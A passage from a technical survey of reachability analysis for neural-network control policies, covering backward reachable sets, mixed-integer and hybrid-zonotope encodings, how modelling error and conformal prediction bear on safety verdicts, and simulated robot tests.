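3. Solve the linear programs again, now with the action restricted to lie between these two functions. The result is a smaller box.

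The final box contains every state from which the policy leads into the unsafe set. At any such state the real action lies between the two bounds, so the state satisfies all the constraints.

The two-neuron policy again serves as an example, with next state x + a, actions limited to between −1 and 0, and an unsafe set of [0, 0.2]. The first operation gives the search region [0, 1.2]. Over this region x + 0.5 is always positive, so one neuron is exactly linear. The other has a kink at 0.5, and CROWN bounds its output between x − 0.5 and 0.583x. The action then lies between −1 and −0.417x − 0.5, and the next state between x − 1 and 0.583x − 0.5. This range overlaps [0, 0.2] only when x is between 0.857 and 1.2. The true set of predecessors is [1, 1.2], so the box [0.857, 1.2] contains all of them, along with states between 0.857 and 1 that do not lead to the unsafe set.

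Rober and colleagues leave out modelling error, but it is easy to add to the linear programs as a set of variables d restricted to D. The box then contains every state from which some error in D leads into the unsafe set.

To go back more steps, the method uses each box as the next target. Initial states outside all these boxes are guaranteed to be in the safe subset. The excess accumulates because each box also includes the predecessors of the previous box's excess states. A second version, ReBReach-LP, reduces the excess by requiring a trajectory to pass through all the later boxes and end in the unsafe set. Rober and colleagues compared BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP on a double integrator, a point whose policy commands its acceleration. BReach-LP took 1.3 s, and its last box had about 23 times the area of the smallest box around the true set. ReBReach-LP took 3.4 s and reduced the ratio to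 3.7.

On the ground robot, BReach-LP proved safety over nine steps for the initial set on which the forward method had been inconclusive. It took 2.35 s, compared with 0.5 s for the forward computation. Rober and colleagues then retrained the policy with a deliberate fault that sent some states towards the obstacle. The fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the initial set, so ReBReach-LP correctly did not certify it as safe. As in a discrete-time forward check, an engineer has to widen the obstacle to cover motion between time steps.

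### Refining the search region

Much of the excess comes from the search region. It allows for every permitted action, so it is usually far larger than the set of true predecessors, and linear bounds fit a network poorly over a large region. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses domain refinement to shrink the search region. It computes a set of possible predecessors, then repeats the computation with that set as the search region. This loses no true predecessors, because each search region contains all of them and the bounds are valid throughout it.

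In the two-neuron example, the second round searches only [0.857, 1.2]. Both neurons are exactly linear on that interval and the action is −1 throughout, so the result is the true set, [1, 1.2].

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, whose flat faces can be at any angle. It bounds the policy and the dynamics together, in the directions set by the target's faces. This gives the faces of the new polytope without solving a linear program for each face. To search over a polytope, DRIP writes each point as a weighted average of the corners and adds a layer at the front of the network to compute this average.

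On a double integrator over five steps, refinement with boxes alone stopped helping after five rounds. When polytopes were used as well, the error in the area of the last set was 371 times smaller than with BReach-LP, at a similar running time of about 0.3 s. But if each step uses k rounds of refinement, the number of faces can grow by a factor of about k with every further step back, and the number of corners can grow even faster. Everett and colleagues suggest enclosing the polytope in a simpler shape if this becomes a problem, which it did not in their examples.

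After 15 rounds of refinement, the ground robot's set of one-step predecessors was tight enough to lie entirely inside the obstacle. A robot outside the obstacle therefore stays outside at the next step and, by induction, at every later step, so a single backward step was enough to prove safety from every start outside the obstacle over an unlimited horizon. The proof assumes exact dynamics. Adding an error set could extend the predecessor set beyond the obstacle's edge, which would invalidate the proof.

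### Nonlinear dynamics and mixed-integer programs

Linear programs can't describe a car that turns, because its motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to nonlinear systems with mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables can select between the straight pieces of a function.

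Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output y. With a binary variable b, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If b = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Curved functions such as the sine have no exact description of this kind, so the program encloses them between piecewise-linear bounds. A learned model made of ReLU neurons could be encoded exactly, like the policy, but this would add more binary variables.

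Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, build on this encoding. Their method, FaBRIC, combines backward and forward steps. It applies to systems of the form

x′ = x + h(f(x) + π(x) + d), with d in D,

where x′ is the next state and h the length of a step. The set D contains disturbances, and it can serve as the error set.

The backward part begins with an outer set, an over-approximation of the may-reach set. A solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some d in D leads into the unsafe set. The resulting box becomes the new search region, as in DRIP. The algorithm, DRiPy, then encodes the system again. The smaller region gives tighter bounds on the dynamics, and some neurons no longer need a binary variable because their inputs can't change sign. DRiPy stops when a round shrinks the volume by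 less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

To handle several steps, DRiPy can either use each box as the next target or encode all the steps in one program. The single program avoids the excess that intermediate boxes add, but it is larger and slower to solve. A hybrid method computes the boxes first and uses them as search regions for the single program.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three systems from the ARCH competition. TORA, a cart with an actuator, and the unicycle, a simple car model, each have four state variables. The attitude benchmark, where the task is to control the orientation of a rigid aircraft, has six. For each system, they trained a small, a medium and a large policy to imitate a conventional optimising controller. The table shows results for the medium policies, computed five steps back from the unsafe set. HyBReach-MILP is the earlier method of Rober, Katz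 and colleagues.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

The attitude benchmark's search region has a volume of about 593,000, so the earlier method ruled out only about a third of it. Refined DRiPy ruled out more than 99.9%. Part of the difference comes from the limit of 900 s per solver call, which HyBReach-MILP often reached. When a solver ran out of time, Akinwande and colleagues used the bound it had proved so far, which is valid but loose. The 125 s for the unicycle is unusually short, since refinement took 1,898 s for the small policy and 1,611 s for the large one. The comparison is only between tools, so even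 the smallest outer set may be much larger than the true set.

An outer set contains only states in the original search region, so the method can miss the start of a dangerous trajectory that passes outside that region. In the unicycle benchmark as printed, the region allows speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at about 1.5, so no backward set within the region could contain any of the initial states, even dangerous ones. The forward tube from the earlier check is a safe choice for the region, as it is for the grid.

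### Which approximation each use needs

To remove all unsafe starts, the computed set has to contain the whole may-reach tube, which for the cart is [1.92, 6]. An under-approximation such as [1.97, 6] would leave out the unsafe start at 1.95, so the check would certify it as safe.

The requirement is reversed when the cart must be guaranteed to arrive at a goal. Suppose the cart should reach a charging station at [5, 6] within 2.8 time units. The slowest cart covers 2.52 in that time, so arrival is certain only from the must-reach tube, [2.48, 6]. An over-approximation such as [2.4, 6] would wrongly include 2.4, from which the slowest cart reaches only 4.92.

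| Question | Set to compute | Approximation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which starts are certainly safe? | May-reach tube of the unsafe set, then remove it | Over |
| Which starts certainly reach the goal? | Must-reach tube of the goal | Under |
| Which starts certainly collide? | Must-reach tube of the unsafe set | Under |

The same enclosure of the dynamics works for all three questions. It contains every real transition and some that can't occur. The extra transitions let more states reach a set under some outcome, so the may-reach tube grows. Fewer states then reach the set under every outcome, so the must-reach tube shrinks.

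BURNS, the method of Sidrane and Tumova, finds states that are certain to reach a goal. It samples a state from which the policy reaches the goal, then solves a mixed-integer program for the smallest distance from that state at which another state might miss the goal. Every state closer to the sample than this distance must reach the goal. These states fill a box if distance is measured in the ∞-norm. The union of many such boxes under-approximates the backward reachable set.

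Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot in the plane over seven steps. With 5, 15 and 25 boxes per step, the unions of boxes covered about 59%, 88% and 94% of the true set and took 3.1, 8.5 and 13.2 minutes. The seventh step alone took more than half the time, because the program grows with every step. The runs with 15 and 25 boxes certified that every start in one candidate set reaches the goal, but 5 boxes were too few to certify it. No run certified a second candidate set, but that doesn't prove that any of its starts miss the goal.

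Akinwande and colleagues compute under-approximations differently. They look for an inner set, a box inside the outer set whose forward over-approximation lies entirely within the goal. Three procedures propose such boxes:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward check passes.
- CRISP samples states from the outer box, keeps those whose successors are certain to lie in the goal, and fits the largest box it can within their convex hull.
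- CLEAN fits the largest box that contains none of the failed samples, which helps when the backward set has holes.

CRISP and CLEAN only produce candidates, because a box without failed samples may still contain bad states between the samples. A forward computation has to confirm each candidate before the program accepts it.

On TORA with the medium policy, BURNS found a set 1.7 times as large as CRISP's but took 33 s, compared with 9 s for CRISP. On the harder benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues' reimplementation of BURNS found no usable set. BURNS samples from the whole domain, where suitable states are rare, and in six dimensions even 50 million samples were too few. CRISP found a set of volume 0.034 for the unicycle in 117 s and one of volume 0.0007 for the attitude benchmark in 5,724 s. Both goals have a volume of 1, so these guarantees cover very few starting states.

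### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides the horizon into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. The system avoids the unsafe set if two conditions hold:

- None of the forward sets up to step F touches the unsafe set.
- The forward set at step F touches none of the backward outer sets for 0 to B steps.

To prove arrival at a goal, the forward set at step F must instead lie inside the backward inner set.

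For cart starts in [0, 1.9], the 28 steps can be divided into 21 forward and 7 backward. The forward steps carry the cart no further than 1.9 + 2.31 = 4.21. The backward steps extend the unsafe set down to 5 − 0.77 = 4.23. The two sets don't meet, so these starts are safe. A purely forward check also shows that they are safe, with the same margin, since it ends at 4.98, which is 0.02 short of the missing track. Dividing the horizon helps in systems where a long computation in one direction is slow or gives loose bounds.

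Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with a purely forward method that uses the same kind of encoding. One forward run proves both that the system avoids the unsafe set and that it reaches the goal, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. These are the times for the medium policies:

| Benchmark | Steps, forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
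|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

For a safety check alone, FaBRIC was 4.5 times as fast on the unicycle and 1.7 times as fast on the attitude benchmark, but it took three times as long on TORA. It took nearly twice as long as the forward method to prove both properties on the attitude benchmark. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues kept at least three quarters of the steps forward. They chose each split between forward and backward steps by hand.

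FaBRIC gives one result for the whole initial set. If the check fails, the backward sets don't show which starting states are safe, because they only describe states late in the run. To find the safe subset, an engineer can split the initial set into cells and run FaBRIC on each, or continue the outer backward sets to the start of the run.

### Exact sets for linear systems

With linear dynamics and a ReLU policy, an exact backward set is possible. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute it as a hybrid zonotope, which is the set of all points

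x = c + Gξ + Hβ, with Pξ + Qβ = r,

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. An ordinary zonotope has only the centre c and the term Gξ. The binary entries in β let a hybrid zonotope consist of many separate flat-sided pieces, so it can have holes and inward corners.

The graph of a ReLU is two straight segments, and one binary entry selects between them. Zhang and colleagues link the neurons layer by layer to represent the policy's graph, the set of all pairs of a state and its action. To go one step back, they keep the pairs whose next state lies in the target and read off the states. This only adds equations to the description and needs no optimisation.

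In a test on a double integrator controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons, building five exact backward sets took 0.045 s. Checking them against the initial set took another 0.64 s and found no overlap, which proved the policy safe over five steps. BReach-LP took 1.23 s and ReBReach-LP took 11.7 s, and both raised a false alarm because their boxes overlapped the initial set. An overlap between exact sets, by contrast, always contains a real counterexample for the model.

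Exact sets take more computation to check. Each step back adds one binary entry for each of the 15 hidden neurons and the two units that enforce the action limits, so the five-step set had 85. Checking for an overlap requires solving a mixed-integer program, which in the worst case means considering 2⁸⁵ combinations, although solvers normally exclude most of them early. A policy with 300 hidden neurons would need 6,000 binary entries over 20 steps. Letting these entries vary continuously between −1 and 1 turns the check into a linear program, but the set is then an over-approximation, so false alarms are possible again.

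The result is exact with respect to the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the method still applies when the model has errors, provided those errors lie within a known hybrid zonotope, such as a box. For nonlinear dynamics, the method uses piecewise-linear bounds, so the result is an over-approximation.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the method to systems in which both the dynamics model and the policy are learned networks with memory. To limit computation, Zhang and Xu cap the number of binary entries. Where the cap requires it, they replace a neuron's two segments with the triangle that encloses them, ranking the neurons by the triangle's area, which is −lu/2 for an input between l and u. Without a cap, the sets are exact. Because the networks have memory, the same physical state can lead to different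 futures depending on what came before. Zhang and Xu assume that the memory is zero at the start, so a starting state outside their backward set is safe only for a freshly reset system.

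## How modelling error carries through to the verdict

A verdict applies to the learned model with its error set D. Its meaning for the real machine depends on whether D contains the true error.

### False alarms and false certificates

If the true error lies in D at every state the system visits, a "safe" verdict holds for the real system, because the tube contains the real trajectory. An "unsafe" verdict may still be a false alarm, even when a counterexample supports it, because the real error may never take the sequence of values that leads to the crash. For example, the cart's verdict is "unsafe" with D = ±0.10, but if the real cart never runs more than 2% fast, it gets no further than 4.86, short of the missing track at 5.

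If the true error falls outside D, a "safe" verdict may be false. With D = ±0.05, the cart's tube ends at 4.94, so the policy passes the check, but a cart that starts at 2 and runs 12% fast reaches the gap after 2.68 time units. An "unsafe" verdict may also be wrong when the error falls outside D, but acting on it at worst imposes an unnecessary restriction.

The safe subset shifts in the same way. If the speed error is at most Δ, the cart's safe starts end at 2.2 − 2.8Δ, so each 0.01 added to Δ lowers the edge by 0.028. For Δ = 0.10, the edge is 1.92. If the true error reaches 0.12, the correct edge is 1.864, and the starts between 1.864 and 1.92 are wrongly certified as safe. If the true error never exceeds 0.05, every start in [0, 2] is safe, and the check with Δ = 0.10 rejects the top 4% unnecessarily.

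Gupta and Hwang relate the small errors in some of their safe subsets to how conservative the error bound is. Their most accurate subsets came from the model with the widest error box. But they trained separate policies on each model, so this doesn't show that the wide box caused the accuracy.

### Telling a bad policy from a loose bound

An engineer who gets the verdict "unsafe" or "undecided" needs to know what to fix. Two extra computations help.

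1. Compute the forward tube again with zero error. If it touches the unsafe set, and a simulated run of the learned model enters the set too, the policy fails in its own model. A smaller error set can't rescue it.
2. If the zero-error tube misses the unsafe set, search for a counterexample within D.

Trying error sequences at random is a poor way to search. A directed search starts from one simulated run and calculates how the run's closest distance to the unsafe set changes with each error. It adjusts all the errors in the direction that reduces this distance, cuts them back to the limits of D, and repeats. For the cart, every forward error reduces the distance, so the search soon sets every error to +0.10.

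| Zero-error tube | Counterexample within D | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the unsafe set, and a simulated run confirms it | Not needed | The policy | Retrain it, or restrict the starts |
| Misses it | Found | The size of D | Collect more data, improve the model, or restrict the starts |
| Misses it | Not found | A loose computation, or a weak search | Split the initial set, or use a tighter tool |

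When the search finds a counterexample, comparing its error sequence with the recorded residuals can help show whether it is realistic. From position 2, the cart crashes only if its error averages more than 0.071 over the run. Such an average is implausible if the residuals change sign from one step to the next, but if they keep the same sign for a whole run, as they would on a slope, the real cart may well crash as it does in the counterexample.

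### How errors grow over the horizon

A small error in the rate of change can become a large error in position, because a state that is slightly wrong leads to a slightly wrong action and a slightly wrong velocity. Let r be the distance between the real state and the predicted one, and let δ be the largest error in the model's rate of change. Let L be the sensitivity of the closed loop: for two states a distance r apart, the velocities under the policy differ by at most L·r. Then r grows at a rate of at most δ + L·r. Starting from r = 0, this gives

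r(T) ≤ (δ/L)(e^{LT} − 1).

For δ = 0.01 and T = 5, the bound depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Largest deviation at T = 5 |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 110 |

L depends partly on the policy. If the velocity changes by at most Lₓ per unit change in state and Lₐ per unit change in action, and the policy has Lipschitz constant K, then L is at most Lₓ + LₐK. A policy with a large K can therefore magnify the model's errors even when Lₓ and Lₐ are small.

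Gupta and Hwang's widest box allowed an error of 0.00342 per step. Over 50 steps, the bound on the accumulated error is 0.17 if L is close to 0, but 0.76 if L is 0.05 per step, which is more than the 0.7 radius of the robot's starting circle.

The formula also holds for contracting systems, where L is negative and |L| is the rate at which trajectories converge. The deviation then never exceeds δ/|L|. The cart with commanded speed 3 − x has L = −1, so an error of 0.1 displaces it by at most 0.1 over any horizon, which is why its invariant set could end at 3.1.

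The bound assumes the worst direction at every moment, so a computed tube is often narrower. It is still useful for deciding how long a horizon is worth checking. If the predicted path keeps a distance G from the unsafe set, the bound stays below G up to the time

T = ln(1 + LG/δ)/L.

With G = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and L = 1, this time is 3.04. Halving the error δ to 0.005 extends it only to 3.71. With L close to 0, the same change doubles the time from 20 to 40. For a sensitive system, a policy that lowers L therefore extends the time more than a more accurate model does.

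Another way to limit the growth is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) trains many small networks, each mapping the starting state directly to one stretch of the trajectory. An error in an early stretch can't spread to a later one, but a longer horizon needs more networks.

### The error margin

The error margin is the largest error bound Δ at which the verdict is still "safe". For the cart, the fastest run from position 2 must end before 5, so 2 + 2.8(1 + Δ) < 5, which gives Δ < 0.071.

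Other systems rarely allow such a formula, but repeatedly halving the interval that contains the margin works with any tool. The cart is safe with Δ = 0 and unsafe with Δ = 0.10. Further runs show that it is safe at 0.05, unsafe at 0.075, safe at 0.0625 and safe at 0.06875, so after four runs the margin lies between 0.06875 and 0.075. If D has several dimensions, the engineer can scale the whole box by one factor and search for the largest factor that passes.

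A loose tool understates the margin. The tool that adds 0.003 to the cart's position at every step can prove safety only up to Δ = 0.041, although counterexamples exist only above 0.071. The verdict is "undecided" between these two values, and a tighter computation could raise the proven limit by up to 0.030.

Reports of a verdict should include this margin and the measured error. If the measured error is 0.05, the cart's error could grow by 43% before the certificate lapsed. At 0.07, the verdict would also be "safe", but slight wheel wear could make it false.

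### Coverage over many steps

So far we have assumed that the error is either inside D or outside it. If D is a box estimated from data, it contains the error only with some probability, and this must be the probability that the error stays inside D for the whole run.

A run of 100 steps in two dimensions has 200 errors. If they are independent and Gaussian, each has a 99.73% chance of staying inside the three-sigma box, but the probability that all of them do is only 0.9973²⁰⁰, or about 0.58. Raising that probability to 0.95 requires 3.66 standard deviations, which makes the box only 22% wider, but this relies on the Gaussian's thin tails. Using Chebyshev's inequality instead, reaching 0.95 requires 63 standard deviations.

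A run can leave the box once without crashing. Suppose the cart's error at each of its 28 steps is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the ±0.10 box covers three standard deviations on each side. If the errors are independent, about 7% of runs leave the box at least once. But a crash from position 2 requires an average error above 0.071, which is more than 11 times the standard deviation of the average of 28 independent errors (0.0063).

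Now suppose the cart draws one error at the start and keeps it for the whole run. The error at each step has the same distribution as before, but 1.6% of runs from position 2 now crash. The per-step box is identical in both cases, so it can't distinguish a 1.6% crash rate from one that is practically zero. The crash rate depends on how the error builds up along a run, including any correlation between steps.

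### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Conformal prediction can bound that accumulated error directly, without a formula for its distribution. It works as follows.

1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the policy n more times. For each run, compute one number, the score, that measures how far the prediction missed.
3. Choose the failure rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

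The score of a new run is at most q with probability at least 1 − α if the new run and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from a fixed distribution satisfy this condition. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, and at least a share 1 − α of those places lie at or below the k-th. With α = 0.05 and 99 earlier runs, q is the 95th smallest score. With 19 runs it is the largest, and with fewer there is no finite threshold.

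The steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as a single data point and compare two ways to cover all T steps (*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, 2023).

The union-bound version computes a separate threshold for each step, at failure rate α/T. The chance that any step fails is at most the sum of the T rates, which is α. This needs a lot of data. With α = 0.05 and T = 20, the failure rate per step is 0.25%, and a finite threshold requires at least 399 runs. The bound is also loose when errors cluster in the same few runs, because the sum counts those runs many times.

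The time-series version gives each run one score, the largest weighted error,

R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t. If q is the threshold for R, the real state stays within q/w_t of its prediction at every step with probability at least 1 − α. With equal weights, the large errors at the end of a run would dictate the radius at the beginning too. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore let an optimisation program choose the weights that make q as small as possible. It has to use separate runs for this, because weights fitted to the calibration runs would make those runs look better than new ones.

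Cleaveland and colleagues tested the time-series version and the union bound at a target coverage of 95%. For predicted pedestrian paths over 20 steps, the time-series version covered 95.6% of new trajectories on average and the union bound 99.5%. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The union bound covers more because its regions are larger, and the difference in size was greater for the pedestrians. They attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian prediction errors, since the union bound depends on quantiles much further into the tail.

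### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might draw. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 runs and a target of 95%, coverage falls below the target for 43.6% of calibration sets. This is a concern when an engineer computes a tube once and then relies on it, because that tube depends on a single calibration set.

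A higher threshold fixes this. With 100 runs, ordinary conformal prediction sets the threshold at the fifth-largest score. Setting it at the second-largest instead gives at least 95% confidence that the actual coverage is 95% or more. Statisticians call this two-level guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It requires at least 59 runs, whatever the horizon, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

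If the tube is already fixed, the holdout method is simpler than conformal prediction. It runs the system afresh, counts the runs that leave the tube, and calculates the highest failure rate compatible with that count. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) show in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that a conformal bound based on the same count is always weaker. Conformal prediction requires a failure rate chosen in advance, so a bound based on an observed count has to hold for every count that could have occurred. For no failures in 100 runs and 95% confidence, their formulas give a failure rate of at most 3.0% with the holdout method and 7.3% with the conformal one. However, conformal prediction can resize the tube to meet a target failure rate.

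### Two conformal reachability methods

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* presents ReCORS, which trains a one-step neural model and a policy together. During training, an additional network estimates the conformal radii, so the program can adjust the policy by gradient descent to keep the inflated predictions out of the unsafe set. The certificate itself comes from fresh data:

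1. Run the finished policy 1,000 times and compute a radius for each step, at a failure rate of α = 0.1 for the whole trajectory.
2. Draw N = 2,000 new starts. From each, predict the trajectory, surround every predicted state with its radius, and see whether any of these sets touches the unsafe set.
3. Let p be the share of starts that pass. The probability that a run from a random start stays safe is then at least

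(p − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − β), with β = 0.05.

The square root allows for the finite sample of starts, and β is the chance that this allowance is too small. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula gives only 0.83, mostly because of the 10% that the radii may miss.

The theorem assumes that the radii reach their coverage from every individual start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that coverage only on average over starts, so the runs that leave their radii may all begin at starts that passed. A bound that allows for this subtracts α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, and uses a PAC threshold. The two bounds differ little when nearly every start passes, but when only half pass, multiplying the first two factors gives 0.42 and subtracting α gives 0.37.

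In the experiments, ReCORS kept a pole balanced on a cart for at least 50 steps with a high guaranteed probability, while none of the five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the quadrotors, two of the other methods matched its guarantees, but only because their quadrotors had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward. On other tasks, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had much weaker guarantees.

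The union-bound and time-series versions gave nearly the same results in most tasks, and the union bound did best on the 2D quadrotor. The paper's explanation is that the errors hardly grew over time, so the best weights were almost equal. But for the two versions to agree, the large errors must also fall at different steps in different runs, so that the union bound counts few of them twice. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, the union bound also has no finite radius beyond 100 steps.

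Huang and colleagues calibrate a different kind of tube. They fit a linear model to 100 recorded trajectories and push the initial set and all permitted inputs through it as zonotopes. For each of another 100 trajectories, they predict the whole path from its start and its recorded inputs, and divide the error at each step by the typical error at that step. The largest of these scaled errors is the trajectory's score. The second-largest of the 100 scores sets the size of an error box, which they add to the zonotope at each step. With 95% confidence, the resulting sets contain at least 95% of new trajectories at every step.

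The calibration was repeated 1,000 times on a system with five state variables. Fewer than 95% of trajectories had scores below the stricter threshold in 3.7% of the repetitions, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary threshold. The stricter threshold enlarged the final set by 27% with 100 calibration runs and by 3% with 5,000.

Calibrating the error of whole trajectories had a larger effect. When Huang and colleagues instead calibrated one-step errors and added an error box at every step, the final set was 11 times as large. Adding a box at every step allows for errors that all push the same way, whereas the accumulated error of a recorded run already reflects any cancellation between steps.

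Both methods leave out some runs by design, and those runs may be the ones that crash. Suppose the real cart always runs 10% fast and starts at a random point in [0, 2]. It crashes when it starts between 1.92 and 2, which happens in 4% of runs. A tube that covers the other 96% can end just short of the gap, so a 95% guarantee is correct even though 4% of runs crash. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that conformal coverage concerns probability mass. Coverage shows how closely a computed set matches the true one only if the system and the distribution meet extra conditions.

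### When deployment differs from calibration

If an operator always starts this cart at position 2, it crashes every time, even though the 95% guarantee was correct for random starts. The new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the rank-counting argument doesn't apply to them. As long as D contains the error, a worst-case tube avoids this problem because it covers every start in the initial set.

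How much coverage is lost depends on what the score measures. Huang and colleagues compared their prediction-error score with two methods that calibrate on the positions of the states, one with a model and one without. They kept the calibration data and changed the test runs. The table shows the percentage of new trajectories that stayed inside the sets:

| Test runs | Prediction error | Positions, with model | Positions, no model |
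|---|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the initial set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller instead of random inputs | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The prediction error changes little under a new controller because it consists of noise, which doesn't depend on the controller, and model error, which was small here. The tradeoff is a final set about six times as large in volume. If a neural-network model is inaccurate in some regions, a new controller could change the error much more. Huang and colleagues show how to enlarge the sets by a bound on the model error, but leave finding that bound from data to future work.

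Hashemi and colleagues instead allow for a stated amount of shift. They measure it by the total variation distance τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the simulated and real distributions of the score. To cover 95% of real runs, the threshold has to cover roughly 0.95 + τ of the simulated ones. For a powertrain model with 27 state variables, they set τ to 4% and used 10,000 calibration runs. This moves the threshold from the 9,501st smallest score to the 9,902nd. At τ = 5%, there would be no finite threshold. τ can't be determined from the simulator alone, so someone has to estimate it from real runs or assume it.

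Sometimes the operator can observe what has changed. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a planner that measures a quantity such as traffic density while it operates. A generative model, trained on how behaviour varies with that quantity, produces synthetic runs for the current value, and the planner uses them to recalibrate. Another correction accounts for the difference between synthetic and real behaviour.

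A policy that changes after calibration creates its own shift. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that drives near a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian may stray from a predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan makes the old calibration runs obsolete. Their correction adds a term for the size of the change:

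new radius = q + B · (largest change in the car's actions),

where q is the threshold measured under the old plan and B bounds how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond. The new plan in turn depends on the new radius, so the program has to solve for both together.

Each round had 1,000 simulated runs and a target of keeping 90% of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region. When the program recalibrated after each round without the correction, this coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan stopped changing. When the program kept the first, uncorrected radius throughout, coverage stayed near zero. With the correction, coverage met the target in every round, and the radius still shrank from its cautious starting value.

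In a second test, with a quadcopter flying among five others, coverage held even without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other craft had learned to avoid colliding with one another, so they reacted little to a change of plan.

The same problem can occur with a machine that works alone when further training changes its policy, so the calibration runs, like the validation data, should come from the final policy. The correction is useful for the first runs of a new policy, before there are any data on that policy.

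## Testing the verdict against simulation and real systems

A wrong verdict is hard to spot on a real machine because nobody knows the true safe subset. In a simulator, an engineer knows the true dynamics and can compare the verdict with what happens. Gupta and Hwang did this for a ground robot and an aerial robot.

### Ten policies in simulation

The ground robot's policy chooses a speed and a direction. The robot starts anywhere in a circle of radius 0.7 around the origin and has to reach a circle of radius 0.5 around the point (6, 4.5). Obstacles 1 and 2 are rectangles centred on (1.5, 4.5) and (4, 1.5), respectively.

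Gupta and Hwang tested nine policies, taken after 100, 300 and 600 training episodes with each of three learned models, which were trained on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples. For each policy, they computed one forward tube with the learned model and its error set, and another with the true dynamics. The two tubes were similar in every case. All nine policies were safe with respect to obstacle 1 and unsafe because of obstacle 2, and the check classified all of them correctly. Obstacle 2 was the more likely problem because its centre is 1.2 from the straight line between start and goal, compared with 2.7 for obstacle 1.

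They also compared each safe subset with sampled trajectories from the initial set. The match was closest for the first model. For the third model, the check correctly identified one policy as having no safe start. There were small errors for the other policies of the second and third models. The share of safe starts didn't rise consistently with more data or longer training, so neither can replace the check.

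Gupta and Hwang don't report how many starting states the check classified wrongly. Such a count should list the two kinds of error separately, because certifying an unsafe state can cause a crash, while rejecting a safe one only narrows the operating range.

The aerial robot's state is its three spatial coordinates. It has to fly from the ground to a goal 4.5 units up, past two cylinders of radius 0.5. Gupta and Hwang tested one policy, trained on a model with 1,000 samples. The forward tube touched one cylinder, and the computed safe subset was smaller than the one the sampled trajectories showed. The computation erred on the side of caution, whereas the wrong sign on the error term would tend to enlarge the safe subset.

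All ten policies were unsafe, so a program that always printed "unsafe" would have classified them just as well. Obstacle 1 gives nine results that could count as "safe", but it may have been too far from the route to be a hard case. The safe subsets are better evidence, because a program can't match their boundaries by always giving the same answer.

The experiments hardly tested the error set either. The learned models were so accurate that a much smaller D would probably have led to the same verdicts. A proper test needs a noticeably wrong model and at least one policy that is truly safe but passes close to an obstacle. Both systems were small, with two and three state variables. They were also simulated, although Gupta presents the method as a way to prepare such controllers for hardware.

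### Errors in the perceived state

Lin and colleagues tested their grid method, RoVer-CoRe, on two simulated vehicles that steer by an estimate of their own state.

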